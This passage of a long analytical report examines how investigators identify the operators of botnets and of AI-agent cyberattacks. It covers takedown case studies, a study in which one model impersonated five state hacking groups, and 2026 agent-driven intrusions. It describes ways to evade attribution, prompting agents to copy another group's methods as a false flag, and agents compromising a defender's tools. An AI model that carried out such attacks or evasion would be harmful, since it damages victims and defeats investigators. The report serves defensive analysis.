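A second route to the operator helps more than either. Say there is also a chain through the model provider, with a 0.5 chance of surviving. Investigators then fail only if both chains fail:

1 − (1 − 0.13) × (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.57

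That is the best case because it assumes the two chains are independent. A victim who notices the attack late is likely to lose records from both. If the infrastructure chain survives only when the model chain does, it adds nothing and the total stays at 0.5.

By the same arithmetic, using too many companies can make an attacker easier to identify. If an attack passes through twenty companies, each with only a 0.05 chance of having kept something that identifies the operator, the chance that at least one did is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. An attacker would be safer staying with one company that keeps poor records. This again assumes that the chances are independent, and a careful operator can make them less so by taking the same precautions everywhere.

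### What disposal leaves behind

Abandoning a machine doesn't delete the account that rented it. One reused account can link attacks that share no addresses, as the agents' storage account on Organization 1 linked the Hugging Face intrusion to the one at OpenAI. Payment records also remain, though some are harder to trace. NSOCKS customers, for example, pay in cryptocurrency for 24 hours' use of a connection.

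Keys and certificates often outlast machines because operators copy the same setup onto each new machine. Lumen tracked about 200 servers a day that were running Rhadamanthys, a data-stealing program for hire, using traffic records and patterns in the servers' security certificates. The rest of the industry was tracking roughly a fifth as many.

Attackers also need somewhere to keep their tools. SystemBC had thousands of disposable machines, but a single address appeared to be the only host of its malware and the source of the attacks that recruited new machines. Raptor Train's hijacked devices lasted 17 days on average, compared with 77 for the rented servers that controlled them.

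Agents leave an extra trace because a swarm that keeps losing its machines has to store what it has learned somewhere else, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board. An agent's logs can also contain the operator's instructions, whereas ordinary scripts rarely record what their owner wanted. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* describes logs in which the attacker typed broad, often vague goals and the agents worked out the steps.

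### Whether agents change anything

Most of this is older than AI agents. Raptor Train began in 2020, and people were renting out hijacked home connections well before language models could break into systems. Clark writes that the shift is "one of cost, not capability", and he treats speed and spread-out addresses as things that sophisticated scripts already had. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly finds that the Hugging Face attack was new in its speed and autonomy, not its techniques. Lumen says that generative AI has changed how quickly attackers rebuild their infrastructure, but its examples, such as Raptor Train's job queue and SystemBC's automatic relays, are conventional automation.

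Agents could remove evidence of when human operators work. In Raptor Train, people logged in by hand to manage the control servers almost exclusively during Chinese working hours, Monday to Friday, while automated connections ran around the clock. Lumen used this pattern as part of its case for blaming a Chinese state group. The short lifespans of the devices (17 days) and servers (77 days) had not hidden it. If an agent managed the servers, the pattern would mostly disappear unless the operator checked on the agent at regular times.

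Attackers also launch more attacks when attacks are cheaper. Agents don't change how long a company keeps its logs, but the backlog of cases that Chocron and colleagues expect would increase Q, and some records would expire while the request waited.

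## How botnet takedowns identify operators

Long before AI agents could run an attack, police and security companies were tracing people who hid behind thousands of replaceable machines, mostly in botnet investigations. A botnet is a network of computers, routers or other devices that someone has infected and controls remotely, usually without the owners noticing. Its operator can replace any device that is lost, so investigators learn little from the devices. They look for the servers that send commands to the devices, and then for the people who log in to those servers and pay for them.

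A takedown can stop a botnet from working (disruption) and establish who ran it (attribution). Either can happen without the other, and they can come years apart.

### From an infected device to the control servers

Investigators usually start with a copy of the malware from an infected device. They read its code, or run it in isolation, to find the address it uses to contact its operator. The malware in Raptor Train, the Chinese relay network of hijacked routers and cameras, connected to control servers whose names all ended in w8510.com, according to *People's Republic of China-Linked Actors Compromise Routers and IoT Devices* (2024), by the FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force. Investigators had found more than 80 of these names by September 2024.

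Next, investigators map the rest of the network by tracing the control servers' own connections, because the operator may never connect to those servers directly. Raptor Train's control servers took orders from a tier of management servers, where the operators logged in. Lumen, which can see such connections in the traffic it carries, first identified Raptor Train in July 2023, 14 months before the takedown.

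Investigators can then cut the operator off from the infected devices by sinkholing, which means redirecting the devices to a server the investigators control. If the malware contacts a domain name, they ask a court for permission to seize it, as FBI agent Michael McKeown did for toknowall.com in *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Seizure Warrant*. The organisation that manages the name then points it at the investigators' server.

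A sinkhole records the address of each device that connects to it, which gives investigators a list of victims. The list doesn't identify the operator, who has no reason to connect.

Seizing domains disrupts a network most when the malware has no other way to reach its operator. In August 2026 the FBI seized the domains behind QScan and QTRouter, a scanning system and a relay network that a Chinese company ran for government hackers. Both tools stopped working because their code contained the domains and relied on them for tasks such as logging in, according to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve*.

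Sality, a botnet based in Russia, was much harder to disrupt because its infected computers passed orders to one another, so no single server was essential. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, credits this peer-to-peer design for the botnet's long survival. US agencies seized its American domains in 2026 while the security firm CrowdStrike helped cut off the infected computers (Kitson, 2026, *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet*).

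### From a seized server to a person

Most evidence about operators comes from the botnet's servers. Investigators serve a warrant on the hosting company and make an image of the disk, which is an exact copy that they can search without altering the original. An image can contain the botnet's software, a log of the orders the server sent, and the addresses from which the botnet's administrators logged in.

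The KimWolf case shows how investigators get from such a server to a person. KimWolf infected millions of devices and used them to flood targets with traffic, at up to about three times the previous record. Peterson (2026), the principal US agent on the case, describes it in *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint*. In December 2025, a Lumen employee noticed KimWolf servers communicating with a machine that Lumen was hosting. The machine was the botnet's control server, which Lumen hosted only briefly. Peterson used a search warrant to obtain its source code, attack logs and login records.

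The attack logs listed thousands of attacks, and several victims confirmed the dates and times. The login records were harder to use because the administrator had connected through VPNs and proxies, which replace a user's address with one of their own. Peterson reached a name by comparing several companies' records:

1. Someone had used two of the VPN addresses in the server's login records to log in to two Discord accounts at around the same time. The owner of those accounts had posted about running the botnet.
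2. The owner had also logged in to the Discord accounts from home internet addresses in the Ottawa area.
3. Someone had used several of the same addresses to log in to Google accounts, one of which was in the name of Jacob Butler. Cookies showed that a single device had opened all three of the Google accounts that Peterson lists.
4. The internet provider had assigned one home address to Butler's house from 24 to 26 September 2025. On each of those days, someone had used it to log in to both Discord accounts.

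None of these records connected the server directly to the house. The Discord accounts connected the two only because their owner had used them both with and without a VPN.

One matching VPN address would have proved little because many customers share each address. Take an invented VPN company with 10,000 customers and 500 addresses, and suppose that each customer uses 20 of the addresses, at random, during the relevant period. The chance that an unconnected customer has used a particular address is 20/500, or 0.04. The number of customers who would match by coincidence is then about

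one address: 10,000 × 0.04 = 400

two addresses: 10,000 × 0.04² = 16

three addresses: 10,000 × 0.04³ ≈ 0.6

Two matches would still leave 16 suspects. Comparing login times would narrow the list further, but real customers don't choose addresses at random. People who always pick the nearest server share the same few addresses with their neighbours, which makes coincidental matches more common.

Peterson also had evidence besides the addresses. The server's software came from a code repository where a user called "Dort" had a profile, and an informant said that Dort was Butler. Peterson warns that this informant, who admits taking part, may be biased. After Canadian police searched Butler's house in March 2026, they told Peterson that they had found videos Butler had recorded of himself launching attacks. Butler had earlier denied any involvement to the journalist Brian Krebs, and no court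 has tested the evidence yet.

US agents seized KimWolf's infrastructure at the time of the search, but experts told Peterson that the botnet was soon operating again and sending its orders through Tor, a network that hides where its users and servers are.

### Companies that investigators named on the day of the takedown

An operator runs a botnet through an application called a control panel. Raptor Train's panel, Sparrow, ran on the management servers alongside a database of the devices the botnet had hijacked. In June 2024 the database held more than 1.2 million records, including over 385,000 devices in the United States, although only about 260,000 devices worldwide were then part of the network. Investigators could therefore count past victims as well as current ones, even if their devices no longer carried any trace of the malware.

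The panel also contained evidence of who had built it. According to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China*, it was prominently labelled "KRLab", a public brand of Integrity Technology Group, a company listed on a Chinese stock exchange. The panel's users connected from addresses on China Unicom's Beijing network. Flax Typhoon, a group that had broken into American organisations, had connected from the same addresses to the systems it used in those intrusions.

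The label is good evidence of who made the panel, since a company has little reason to put a rival's brand on a product it sells. It doesn't show who used the panel, because Integrity let customers log in and control devices themselves. The addresses connect the panel's users with the intrusions, but an address in Beijing could belong to a customer or to the company. The FBI concluded that Integrity was responsible for the intrusions as well as the botnet. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned the company, and ASIS International reports that the Treasury also found that Flax Typhoon had routinely exchanged data with Integrity's infrastructure during attacks in 2022 and 2023.

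Disruption and attribution both came on 18 September 2024. The FBI had taken over the control servers and used them to send the infected devices a command that disabled the malware. During the operation, someone tried to stop it by flooding the FBI's own servers with traffic, but failed.

The same thing happened with QScan and QTRouter on 26 August 2026. The FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) attributes the tools to a group called QTFY and the group to a company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology. But investigators had been examining QTFY's infrastructure since 2018, according to The Record, and had traced addresses from a 2019 attack on NASA to locations and email accounts in China. One account, which contained the group's name, received complaints about attacks in November 2019 and August 2020. Hosting companies usually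 forward such complaints to the customer who rents the machine, so this was probably the contact address for a rented server.

QTFY was easier to identify than its customers. Unusual software identifiers showed investigators that QTFY's staff and Chinese government personnel were using QTRouter from four parts of China. The advisory also lists two units of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, among QTFY's business partners. However, The Record reports that QTFY also had customers outside the government, so tracing an intrusion to QTRouter would not show who was behind it. eSecurity Planet's *FBI Seizes Domains Behind China-Linked Hacking Operation* notes that prosecutors had charged nobody.

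### When the name and the takedown are years apart

911 S5 sold access to home internet connections it had hijacked in nearly 200 countries. Fortune (2024) reports that its alleged operator, Yunhe Wang, made at least $99 million by reselling this access to criminals. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), court documents allege that Wang controlled about 150 dedicated servers, 76 of them leased from American providers. A service this large leaves business records, and US investigators can use a warrant to obtain those held by American hosting companies.

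Krebs had published Wang's name in 2022, before the takedown, as SecurityWeek recounts. 911 S5's operators shut the service down shortly afterwards, but it came back in October 2023 as Cloud Router. Police arrested Wang on 24 May 2024, and the operation also seized 23 domains and more than 70 servers. Attribution thus came about two years before lasting disruption, and publicity alone had only led the operators to rename the service.

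The US government disrupted the Qakbot botnet 21 months before it publicly named an operator. Criminals used Qakbot to get into companies' computers and then let ransomware gangs in. In August 2023 the FBI redirected traffic from infected computers to its own servers, which sent the computers a program that removed the malware. On 22 May 2025 the government unsealed an indictment of Rustam Gallyamov of Moscow. It also asked a court to let it keep more than $24 million in cryptocurrency it had seized from him, according to the Justice Department's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme*. Prosecutors believe he is in Russia.

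Investigators may have known Gallyamov's name well before the 21 months were up. The Justice Department's *Resources for Victims of the Qakbot Malware* dates the indictment to 2 May, so prosecutors kept it secret for almost three weeks. SecurityScorecard, a security company that helped, describes years of tracking Qakbot's infrastructure. Public dates show when a government chose to name someone, which can be long after it identified them. The FBI had already named Peter Levashov as the operator of Kelihos, an older botnet, when it applied for the warrant to disrupt the network.

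### Cleaning routers without naming anyone

Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, used the KV botnet to hide its intrusions into American infrastructure such as power and water systems. In December 2023 the FBI deleted the malware from hundreds of routers in the United States and blocked them from contacting the botnet's controllers. The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* explains that restarting a router removed the block and left the router open to reinfection unless the owner took further steps.

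The announcement named no company or person as the botnet's operator. The US government had already attributed the hacking to China in May 2023, seven months before the operation. It was therefore more confident about the sponsor than the operator, as Mandiant was with APT1. Cleaning the routers was unlikely to help find the operator, because the FBI collected no content from them.

The hackers did not rebuild the same network. Lumen, which discovered the KV botnet, found that the part carrying Volt Typhoon's traffic became largely defunct. A related part, called JDY, which scans the internet for vulnerable systems, shrank to about 650 devices in January 2024 but had grown to more than 1,500 by 2026. It once used only two models of Cisco router and now uses devices from at least seven manufacturers. Its operators manage it through Tor, so even someone who seized a control server would have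 trouble finding where they logged in from. *China's Private Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) describes a cycle in which the US finds and disrupts a network and China builds another.

### Comparing the gaps

| Network | Disruption | Operator publicly named | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qakbot | August 2023 | Rustam Gallyamov, May 2025 | 21 months |
| KV botnet | December 2023 | Nobody at the takedown | Still open when announced |
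| 911 S5 | May 2024 | Yunhe Wang, 2022 (by a journalist) | Name came about two years earlier |
| Raptor Train | September 2024 | Integrity Technology Group, same day | None |
| TheMoon | May 2025 | Four administrators, same announcement | None |
| KimWolf | March 2026 | Jacob Butler, in a US criminal complaint, May 2026 | About two months |
| QScan and QTRouter | August 2026 | Nanjing Xinjiuwei, same day | None |

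The Justice Department's *Botnet Dismantled in International Operation, Russian and Kazakhstani Administrators Indicted* (2025) announced the takedown and the indictment together, but prosecutors had obtained the indictment two days earlier. When a takedown and the operator's name are announced at the same time, investigators generally had the name first and waited to use it. Announcing a takedown warns the operator to delete records and leave, so it makes sense to finish the attribution beforehand.

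The number of servers that police seize is a poor guide to how many people they have identified. Operation Endgame is a European-led campaign against the malware that criminals use to prepare ransomware attacks. When it began in May 2024, police arrested four people and took down more than 100 servers and over 2,000 domains (Fortune, 2024). In November 2025 they took down 1,025 servers, about ten times as many, according to the Europol statement reprinted in *End of the game for cybercrime infrastructure* (Dissent, 2025). *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* (TechRadar) reports one arrest in that phase. It also reports that DanaBot, which an earlier phase had dismantled, has resurfaced.

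The November operation produced a great deal of evidence about victims, covering hundreds of thousands of infected computers and several million stolen passwords and other credentials. CyberScoop reports that the Shadowserver Foundation, which collects data on infections worldwide, sent alerts about one of the three malware services to response teams in 175 countries. Europol also had a principal suspect for that service, so the number of arrests understates investigators' progress in identifying those responsible.

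Takedowns continued in 2026. A further phase of Endgame, from 15 to 19 June, involved eight countries and targeted malware that its makers rented to other criminals, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026). In July the FBI and Google took down NetNut, a commercial proxy network, according to Poireault (2026) in *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*. In November US authorities cleared more than 100 servers of Gootloader, malware they blame for ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, according to Phillips (2026) in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks, seizes web domains*.

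### What carries over to fleets of agents

QScan is probably the closest precedent for a fleet of agents. A central server assigned scanning jobs to worker machines, mostly rented outside China, and a second server collected the results. On one day in 2024 the system completed more than two million jobs. Lumen found that the workers moved to new blocks of addresses on a 30-day cycle, so blocking those addresses achieved little. The central servers were much more stable. QTFY changed the servers' domain names in December 2025, but Lumen lists the old and new names at the same IP addresses, so an investigator who knew one name could find the other.

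A group of agents may also depend on a central store, as OpenAI's agents depended on their message board. Investigators who seize the machine that holds it could learn more than they would from a botnet's control server, because the machine might contain the operator's prompts, the agents' memory files and an API key for a model provider. The key would lead to an account, though possibly a stolen one.

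An attack by AI agents may leave no control server to seize. During the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents sent orders through public datasets and paste sites, and no court would seize a whole public website to stop one user. The harness could also run in a sandbox that disappears when the task ends. KimWolf's control server was at Lumen only briefly, but long enough for an employee to notice it. A ten-minute sandbox would probably be gone before anyone noticed it or obtained a warrant.

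Sinkholing is even less useful against agents that attack from rented computers. It depends on infected devices that keep contacting the same address for orders. These agents need no infected devices, except as relays, and their regular calls go to a language model. Police could hardly redirect a large model provider's domain, because its legitimate customers use it too. They would have to ask the provider to cut off the attacker's account.

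Malware analysis also becomes less useful if every attack uses different malware. Botnet investigators can connect thousands of infections because the devices run much the same program. An agent can write a new tool for each victim, so two victims of the same operator might have no file in common. Analysts would then have to look for similarities in behaviour. Lumen says it already connects new servers to existing campaigns by how they communicate and how quickly the attacker abandons them.

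Agents could make it harder to match logins to people, although this depends on the operator. Peterson could identify a suspect because the owner of the Discord accounts sometimes logged in without a VPN. A harness that sends every connection through a VPN would avoid that lapse, but one that is set up wrongly could record the operator's home IP address in thousands of log entries. People will also keep using their own email and chat accounts, which is where KimWolf's administrator appears to have made a mistake.

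The biggest difference between botnets and agent attacks may be how long they are active. Raptor Train ran for more than four years before its takedown, and investigators followed QTFY for eight years, while OpenAI's agents were active against Hugging Face for five days. The botnets in these cases were also businesses, with customers, payments and, in Integrity's case, a brand name, and much of the evidence comes from that commercial activity. An intelligence service that runs agents for its own purposes doesn't need customers, payments or a brand. If criminals start renting out fleets of agents, as they rent out botnets, they would need customer accounts and a way to be paid, so the methods used against botnets should work better against them.

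An operator can avoid model providers by running an open-weight model privately, but capable models need computers with powerful graphics processors, available for as long as the agents are working. If the operator rents these computers, the hosting company has a contract, a payment record and possibly login records for a machine that lasts much longer than any sandbox. If the operator owns them, police who find the building can seize them.

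## Whether an agent's behaviour reveals who runs it

An investigator who has no server to seize and only expired addresses to follow can still study how the attacker worked. Analysts call an attacker's habits tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs. A tactic is an aim, such as stealing passwords. A technique is one way of achieving that aim, and a procedure is exactly how a particular attacker carries it out, down to the programs and command-line options they use. People change their habits more slowly than their servers, so TTPs should be more useful than most evidence when the infrastructure is disposable. When an agent does the work, though, some of the habits come from its model and harness, which many unrelated people may be using.

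### Recognising a group by its habits

Most analysts describe techniques with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of numbered techniques kept by the American non-profit MITRE. T1550.002, for instance, is "pass the hash", in which an intruder logs in with the scrambled form of a password instead of the password itself. The catalogue also has pages on more than 140 groups, each listing the techniques that researchers have seen the group use. An analyst breaks an intrusion down into techniques, compares them with those pages and with private records, and looks for the closest match.

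A matching technique is weak evidence of who ran an attack if everyone uses it. Nearly all intruders scan for open services, so scanning doesn't help distinguish one group from another. A program that only one group has ever used is far stronger evidence.

Attackers were making it harder to tell them apart by their behaviour long before AI agents existed. Many use the same off-the-shelf tools, such as Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, and some plant evidence that incriminates someone else. Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, put North Korean and Chinese code into Olympic Destroyer, the malware it used against the 2018 Winter Olympics.

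Agents could make it harder to tell attackers apart, because if many of them run the same model with the same tools, their intrusions may look alike. Agents could also make it easier to frame another group, because an attacker could instruct an agent to copy that group's behaviour. These two effects partly conflict, since an agent that always behaves generically would be bad at imitating a particular group.

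### One model plays five groups

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in *Synthetic APTs*. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled and patient group that usually works for a state. The researchers had a single model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, play five well-documented groups. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that develops the harness they used.

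Each group had its own prompt of 3,000 to 4,000 tokens (a few pages of text), written from the group's ATT&CK page. The prompt gave the model an identity, a description of how the group usually operates, and the group's favourite techniques with example commands. Everything else stayed the same, including the tools, the starting machine and the goals. Nobody intervened once a run had begun.

Each agent attacked two simulated networks. One modelled a technology company with about 20 machines. The other, a military training exercise, modelled a hospital and a government agency with about 15 machines and much stricter internal barriers. An AI defender had half an hour to prepare before each attack and then tried to stop it. There were two defenders, one using Opus 4.6 and the other a much smaller model from Alias Robotics. The authors tested all five agents on both networks against each defender,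 in 20 runs of about six hours each.

All ten attacks on the company succeeded, and the agents took full control of 2 to 12 machines. In one run, the agent playing Lazarus, a North Korean group, took control of the company's whole Windows domain within 84 minutes, and the defender never noticed. The ten attacks on the military network failed or ended in stalemate, although one agent took two machines after the defender's session had finished.

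To measure the imitation, the authors had the same model go through the logs and label the agents' actions with ATT&CK techniques. A person then checked the labels. For each group they calculated

precision = observed techniques on the group's public profile ÷ all observed techniques.

| Group the agent played | Country | Techniques observed | On the group's profile | Precision | Machines taken from the Opus 4.6 defender | Machines taken from the smaller defender |
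|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | Russia | 41 | 33 | 80% | 3 | 6 |
| APT28 | Russia | 45 | 32 | 71% | 6 | 12 |
| APT41 | China | 42 | 27 | 64% | 4 | 11 |
| APT44 (Sandworm) | Russia | 42 | 25 | 60% | 2 | 10 |
| Lazarus | North Korea | 38 | 21 | 55% | 8 | 10 |

These figures cover only the attacks on the company. Agents that got stuck at the edge of the military network used too few techniques to compare, in some runs only three. Precision also doesn't measure how many of its group's techniques an agent left out. Across all the runs, an agent used between 4 and 34 per cent of the techniques that were in its group's profile and possible in the simulated network.

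The agents also behaved alike in ways unrelated to their roles. Nearly all of them started by scanning, looking for services and guessing passwords. In eight of the ten runs against the company, they then took over Velociraptor, a program the defender used to inspect and manage its machines. They logged in with credentials unchanged since installation and used the program as their command and control channel. No group's profile includes this technique, so an analyst who saw it could not have linked it to any group.

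Balassone and colleagues conclude that agents undermine TTP-based attribution because intrusions start the same way whoever is behind them, and the agents then converge on new behaviour, such as taking over Velociraptor, that existing catalogues don't include. They also argue that anyone with access to a model can imitate a state group closely enough to frame it.

### Does TTP-based attribution collapse?

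The experiment doesn't support the word "collapse" in the paper's title, partly because it included no agent without a profile. So nobody can tell how much of the 55 to 80 per cent comes from the profile and how much from what Opus 4.6 would have done in that network anyway.

The paper's appendix suggests that the profile may not have mattered much. For each group, it lists more than 50 techniques that researchers have linked to the group and that the simulated networks allowed. Sixteen techniques are on all five lists, including logging in with valid accounts, running PowerShell commands, connecting by SSH and copying the domain's password database. An agent that used only those sixteen would match all five lists perfectly.

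It would have helped to score each run against the other four profiles as well. If the agent playing Lazarus matched APT28's profile as closely as its own, its 55 per cent would mean nothing. The authors describe which techniques the runs had in common but don't calculate these scores. They do name three behaviours that they regard as specific to a role:

- pass the hash, for APT28
- DCSync, for APT29, in which an intruder poses as a domain controller to request password data from a real one
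- tampering with the Linux login system to capture passwords, for APT41

But the paper itself reports that the agents playing APT41, APT44 and Lazarus also passed the hash. The agent playing APT44 also used DCSync, and the agent playing APT28 also captured passwords at login.

The scoring is also partly circular, because the authors wrote the prompts from the ATT&CK pages and then marked the agents against the same pages. A high score therefore shows mainly that the model followed its instructions. The person who checked the labels may also have known which group each agent was playing, since the authors don't mention hiding it.

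The evidence that agents behave alike is better, but the set-up explains some of the similarity. All the agents started from the same machine with the same tools and no inside knowledge, and a human intruder who found Velociraptor's unchanged login would probably have used it too. The paper also overstates the similarity a little. It says every run used the same three opening techniques, but one of the three, active scanning, is missing from the eight techniques listed for one of the APT29 runs.

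The paper claims that defenders could not have used the early activity to tell the roles apart, but no human analyst examined the logs to test this. An experienced analyst would have had plenty of evidence to work with. The real APT29 stays hidden for months or years, while the agent playing it worked for about five hours and set off alarms by guessing passwords. None of the agents deployed custom malware, which is often the best evidence of an attacker's identity, or tried to destroy forensic evidence.

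The paper seems inconsistent about the danger it describes. The abstract says the imitations could be "plausibly mistaken for the real groups", but the discussion says the agents' footprints "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles". The paper's explanation is that agents behave generically at first and follow their roles later, but the techniques they share in the later stages make the second description more convincing.

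The researchers acknowledge that they used one attacking model and, for the main experiments, one harness. A preliminary check with a second harness gave scores in the same range for APT28 and APT29. Two of the researchers developed the second harness, so an outside group still needs to repeat the test.

An agent that perfectly imitated a group's ATT&CK page would reproduce only what researchers have published. Intelligence services and large security companies also keep malware samples, records of a group's servers, lists of its earlier victims and sometimes intercepted conversations. Mandiant traced APT1's machines to Shanghai, for example. An agent imitating APT1 could attack similar victims, but its prompt could not change where its operator is.

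The experiment does show that a rough imitation now takes little skill. To imitate other countries' malware, Sandworm needed programmers who understood it. The prompts in *Synthetic APTs* came from a public website, and the resulting agents took over a company's network. A rough imitation may be enough to fool a hurried analyst or an automated tool. Balassone and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models attributed attacks inconsistently and with too much confidence. A guilty state can also claim that somebody else's agent copied its methods.

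### What gave operators away in 2026

In the best-documented cases of 2026, analysts learned about the operators mainly from the operators' own servers and learned little from what the agents did to their victims.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, got its evidence because an agent made a mistake. The operator was running DeepSeek, a Chinese model, in an open-source harness called Hermes Agent, and sent it orders over the messaging service Telegram. In response to one order, the agent started a file server in the operator's home directory, which exposed the operator's settings, API keys, scripts, target lists and session logs to the open internet. Unit 42's Andy Piazza explains in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* that the researchers could even read the instructions the operator had given the models.

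The operator had been fairly careful until then. They had emptied directories of attack code after use, sent their Claude Code and Codex traffic through a third-party proxy, and changed settings in both tools to leave fewer traces. Unit 42 used the exposed files and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub to find two aliases, knaithe and KnYuan, and to place the operator in Zhuhai, in southern China. It describes the operator as an opportunist who calls themselves a security researcher. It did not publish a real name or name a sponsor.

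*BOSSAI* (2026), by the security company Acronis, describes 12 agents that one operator aimed at hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. According to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026), Acronis is highly confident that the operator is a single person in Hualien, Taiwan. The evidence came from a server that at first looked like a misconfigured development system. It held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations and the operator's command history. The agents could not communicate with one another, so the operator pasted one agent's output into the next by hand, which probably left more human traces. Acronis could not establish whether the operator had a sponsor and presumes that the aim was money.

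In another case, Google attributes a system it calls exploit_agent to Russian speakers, mainly because the code contains comments in Russian, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. One comment, in a settings file, is an instruction to enter API keys there and not in a chat. Google's analysts believe the system carried out the first cyberattack with no person involved at any stage. It compares widely used software before and after a security update, infers what flaw the update fixed, then writes an exploit and runs it. It works fast but leaves a lot of forensic evidence.

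Comments in Russian are weak evidence about the operator, because a language model writes comments in whatever language its user requests, and an attacker could create this false flag with a one-sentence instruction. The instruction about API keys also sounds like a note from a coding assistant to its user, or from a software seller to a customer. If it came from a seller, the Russian speaker wrote the system and someone else may have been running it. A server that the attackers used held data pointing to French media, entertainment and education websites, but that didn't identify the operator either. Google did not name a group or state.

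In July 2026 the security company Hunt.io used three open directories on a server in Hong Kong to find an agent that was attacking Thailand's Ministry of Finance. Hunt.io describes the attack in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*. Paganini's article of the same title quotes the company's assessment, made with low to medium confidence, that the operator speaks Chinese or knows the language intimately. Hunt.io based this on the server's location, Chinese-language traces, and the server's use, both then and earlier, to control particular kinds of malware. An analyst could have found all of this evidence even if a person had been typing the commands. One of those kinds of malware, ShadowPad, is also on the list of APT41's tools in Balassone and colleagues' prompt, but Hunt.io's assessment covers only the operator's language.

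### When the agent picks the victims

Analysts often infer a group's sponsor from its victims, but that inference is less reliable when an agent chooses the victims. In the session Unit 42 recovered, DeepSeek first attacked Langflow and gave up after concluding that few installations were vulnerable. It then chose n8n, a tool for automating office work, partly because attack code for it was popular on GitHub. It found 25,209 n8n installations in China and started testing some of them. An analyst who saw only this activity might have suspected that an enemy of China was responsible.

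The operator's manual attacks were more revealing. The operator returned to one government body in Malaysia over several days, refining the settings and later using a proxy. Unit 42 saw more deliberate intent in these attacks than in the agent's indiscriminate ones.

BOSSAI's victims could also have misled analysts. Taiwan was by far the most heavily targeted country, and the agents took records from Taipei's emergency dispatch system. An analyst who knew only that would probably have suspected Chinese intelligence, but the operator was in Taiwan. Because the operator had asked not to be bothered, the agents decided for themselves that a Honduran military base was out of scope and passed over it, so the list of victims partly reflects the agents' judgement.

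Agents can also hide an operator's working style. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes how researchers at TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security arm, examined three exposed servers behind attacks on Japan. On one server, the open-source platform CyberStrikeAI had divided the work among 44 agents and tested at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them Japanese. It had produced a report on each organisation in the same format, with an index of evidence. Because the platform produced these reports, they show little of how the operator takes notes.

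The second server's operator directed the attack personally and used a language model to help with planning and tools. On the third server, AI had only helped to write scripts. The researchers could describe its operator as experienced, with established practices for automation and managing evidence, and estimated that this person had run at least six campaigns since January. In these three cases, the operator's habits were easiest to see where AI had done least. TrendAI found no evidence that the three servers shared an operator.

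### Identifying the model or the harness

*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), a Unit 42 review of several campaigns, reports that the attackers' agents used standard tools but left distinct operational traces. Such traces may show a defender that an agent was involved, and perhaps which harness it ran in, but they don't identify the operator.

The harnesses are often free for anyone to download. Attackers had already used CyberStrikeAI against Fortinet security appliances before it appeared in the Japanese case. Attackers used Hermes in both the campaign that Unit 42 traced to Zhuhai and the attack on the Thai ministry, but that is no more reason to connect the two than shared use of Metasploit would be. Otto reports that Google has seen other open-source frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI, in attacks on an American aerospace organisation and on targets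 across Asia. The use of a multi-agent system doesn't reveal the type of attacker either, since *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that both state groups and criminals are adopting such systems.

Knowing which harness an attacker uses still helps defenders. ARTEX is an autonomous security-testing framework that attackers have used against organisations in South Korea and Japan. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advises companies on dealing with intrusions that run on ARTEX and similar frameworks, and a company can follow that advice without knowing who the attacker is.

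Identifying the model helps attribution only if the model runs at a provider that keeps records of its customers. TrendAI could not tell which models its attackers used, and neither could Hugging Face in July. BOSSAI's attacking agents ran almost entirely on local models, so no provider had logs of their attacks. Attackers can also take over the AI services of a company they have broken into, as Unit 42 found in another investigation. The provider's records would then lead to the victim's account.

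The parts of a harness that an operator writes are better evidence of who runs an agent than the harness itself. The operator in Zhuhai had added two skills (reusable sets of instructions) to Hermes. One was for breaking into web-based terminals, and the other was for finding targets with the operator's own script for FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Finding the same skills on a second server would link the two operations more firmly than comparing ATT&CK techniques could. But these files stay with the attacker, so victims see only their effects.

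Analysts still depend on older kinds of evidence to tell operators apart. In July, Hunt.io published research on a Chinese-speaking operator who used Claude Code and DeepSeek in intrusions across four countries. Later in the year it found a second campaign with the same pattern of AI use, described in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), but judged it to be separate because the infrastructure, tools and targets were different.

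### Who ends up in the reports

| Case | Source of the evidence | What pointed to the operator | How far the attribution went |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek in Hermes (Unit 42) | Home directory that the agent exposed | Aliases, GitHub activity | One Chinese speaker in Zhuhai, no sponsor named |
| BOSSAI (Acronis) | Operator's server | Command history, agents' conversations and other files | One person in Hualien, with high confidence; sponsor unclear |
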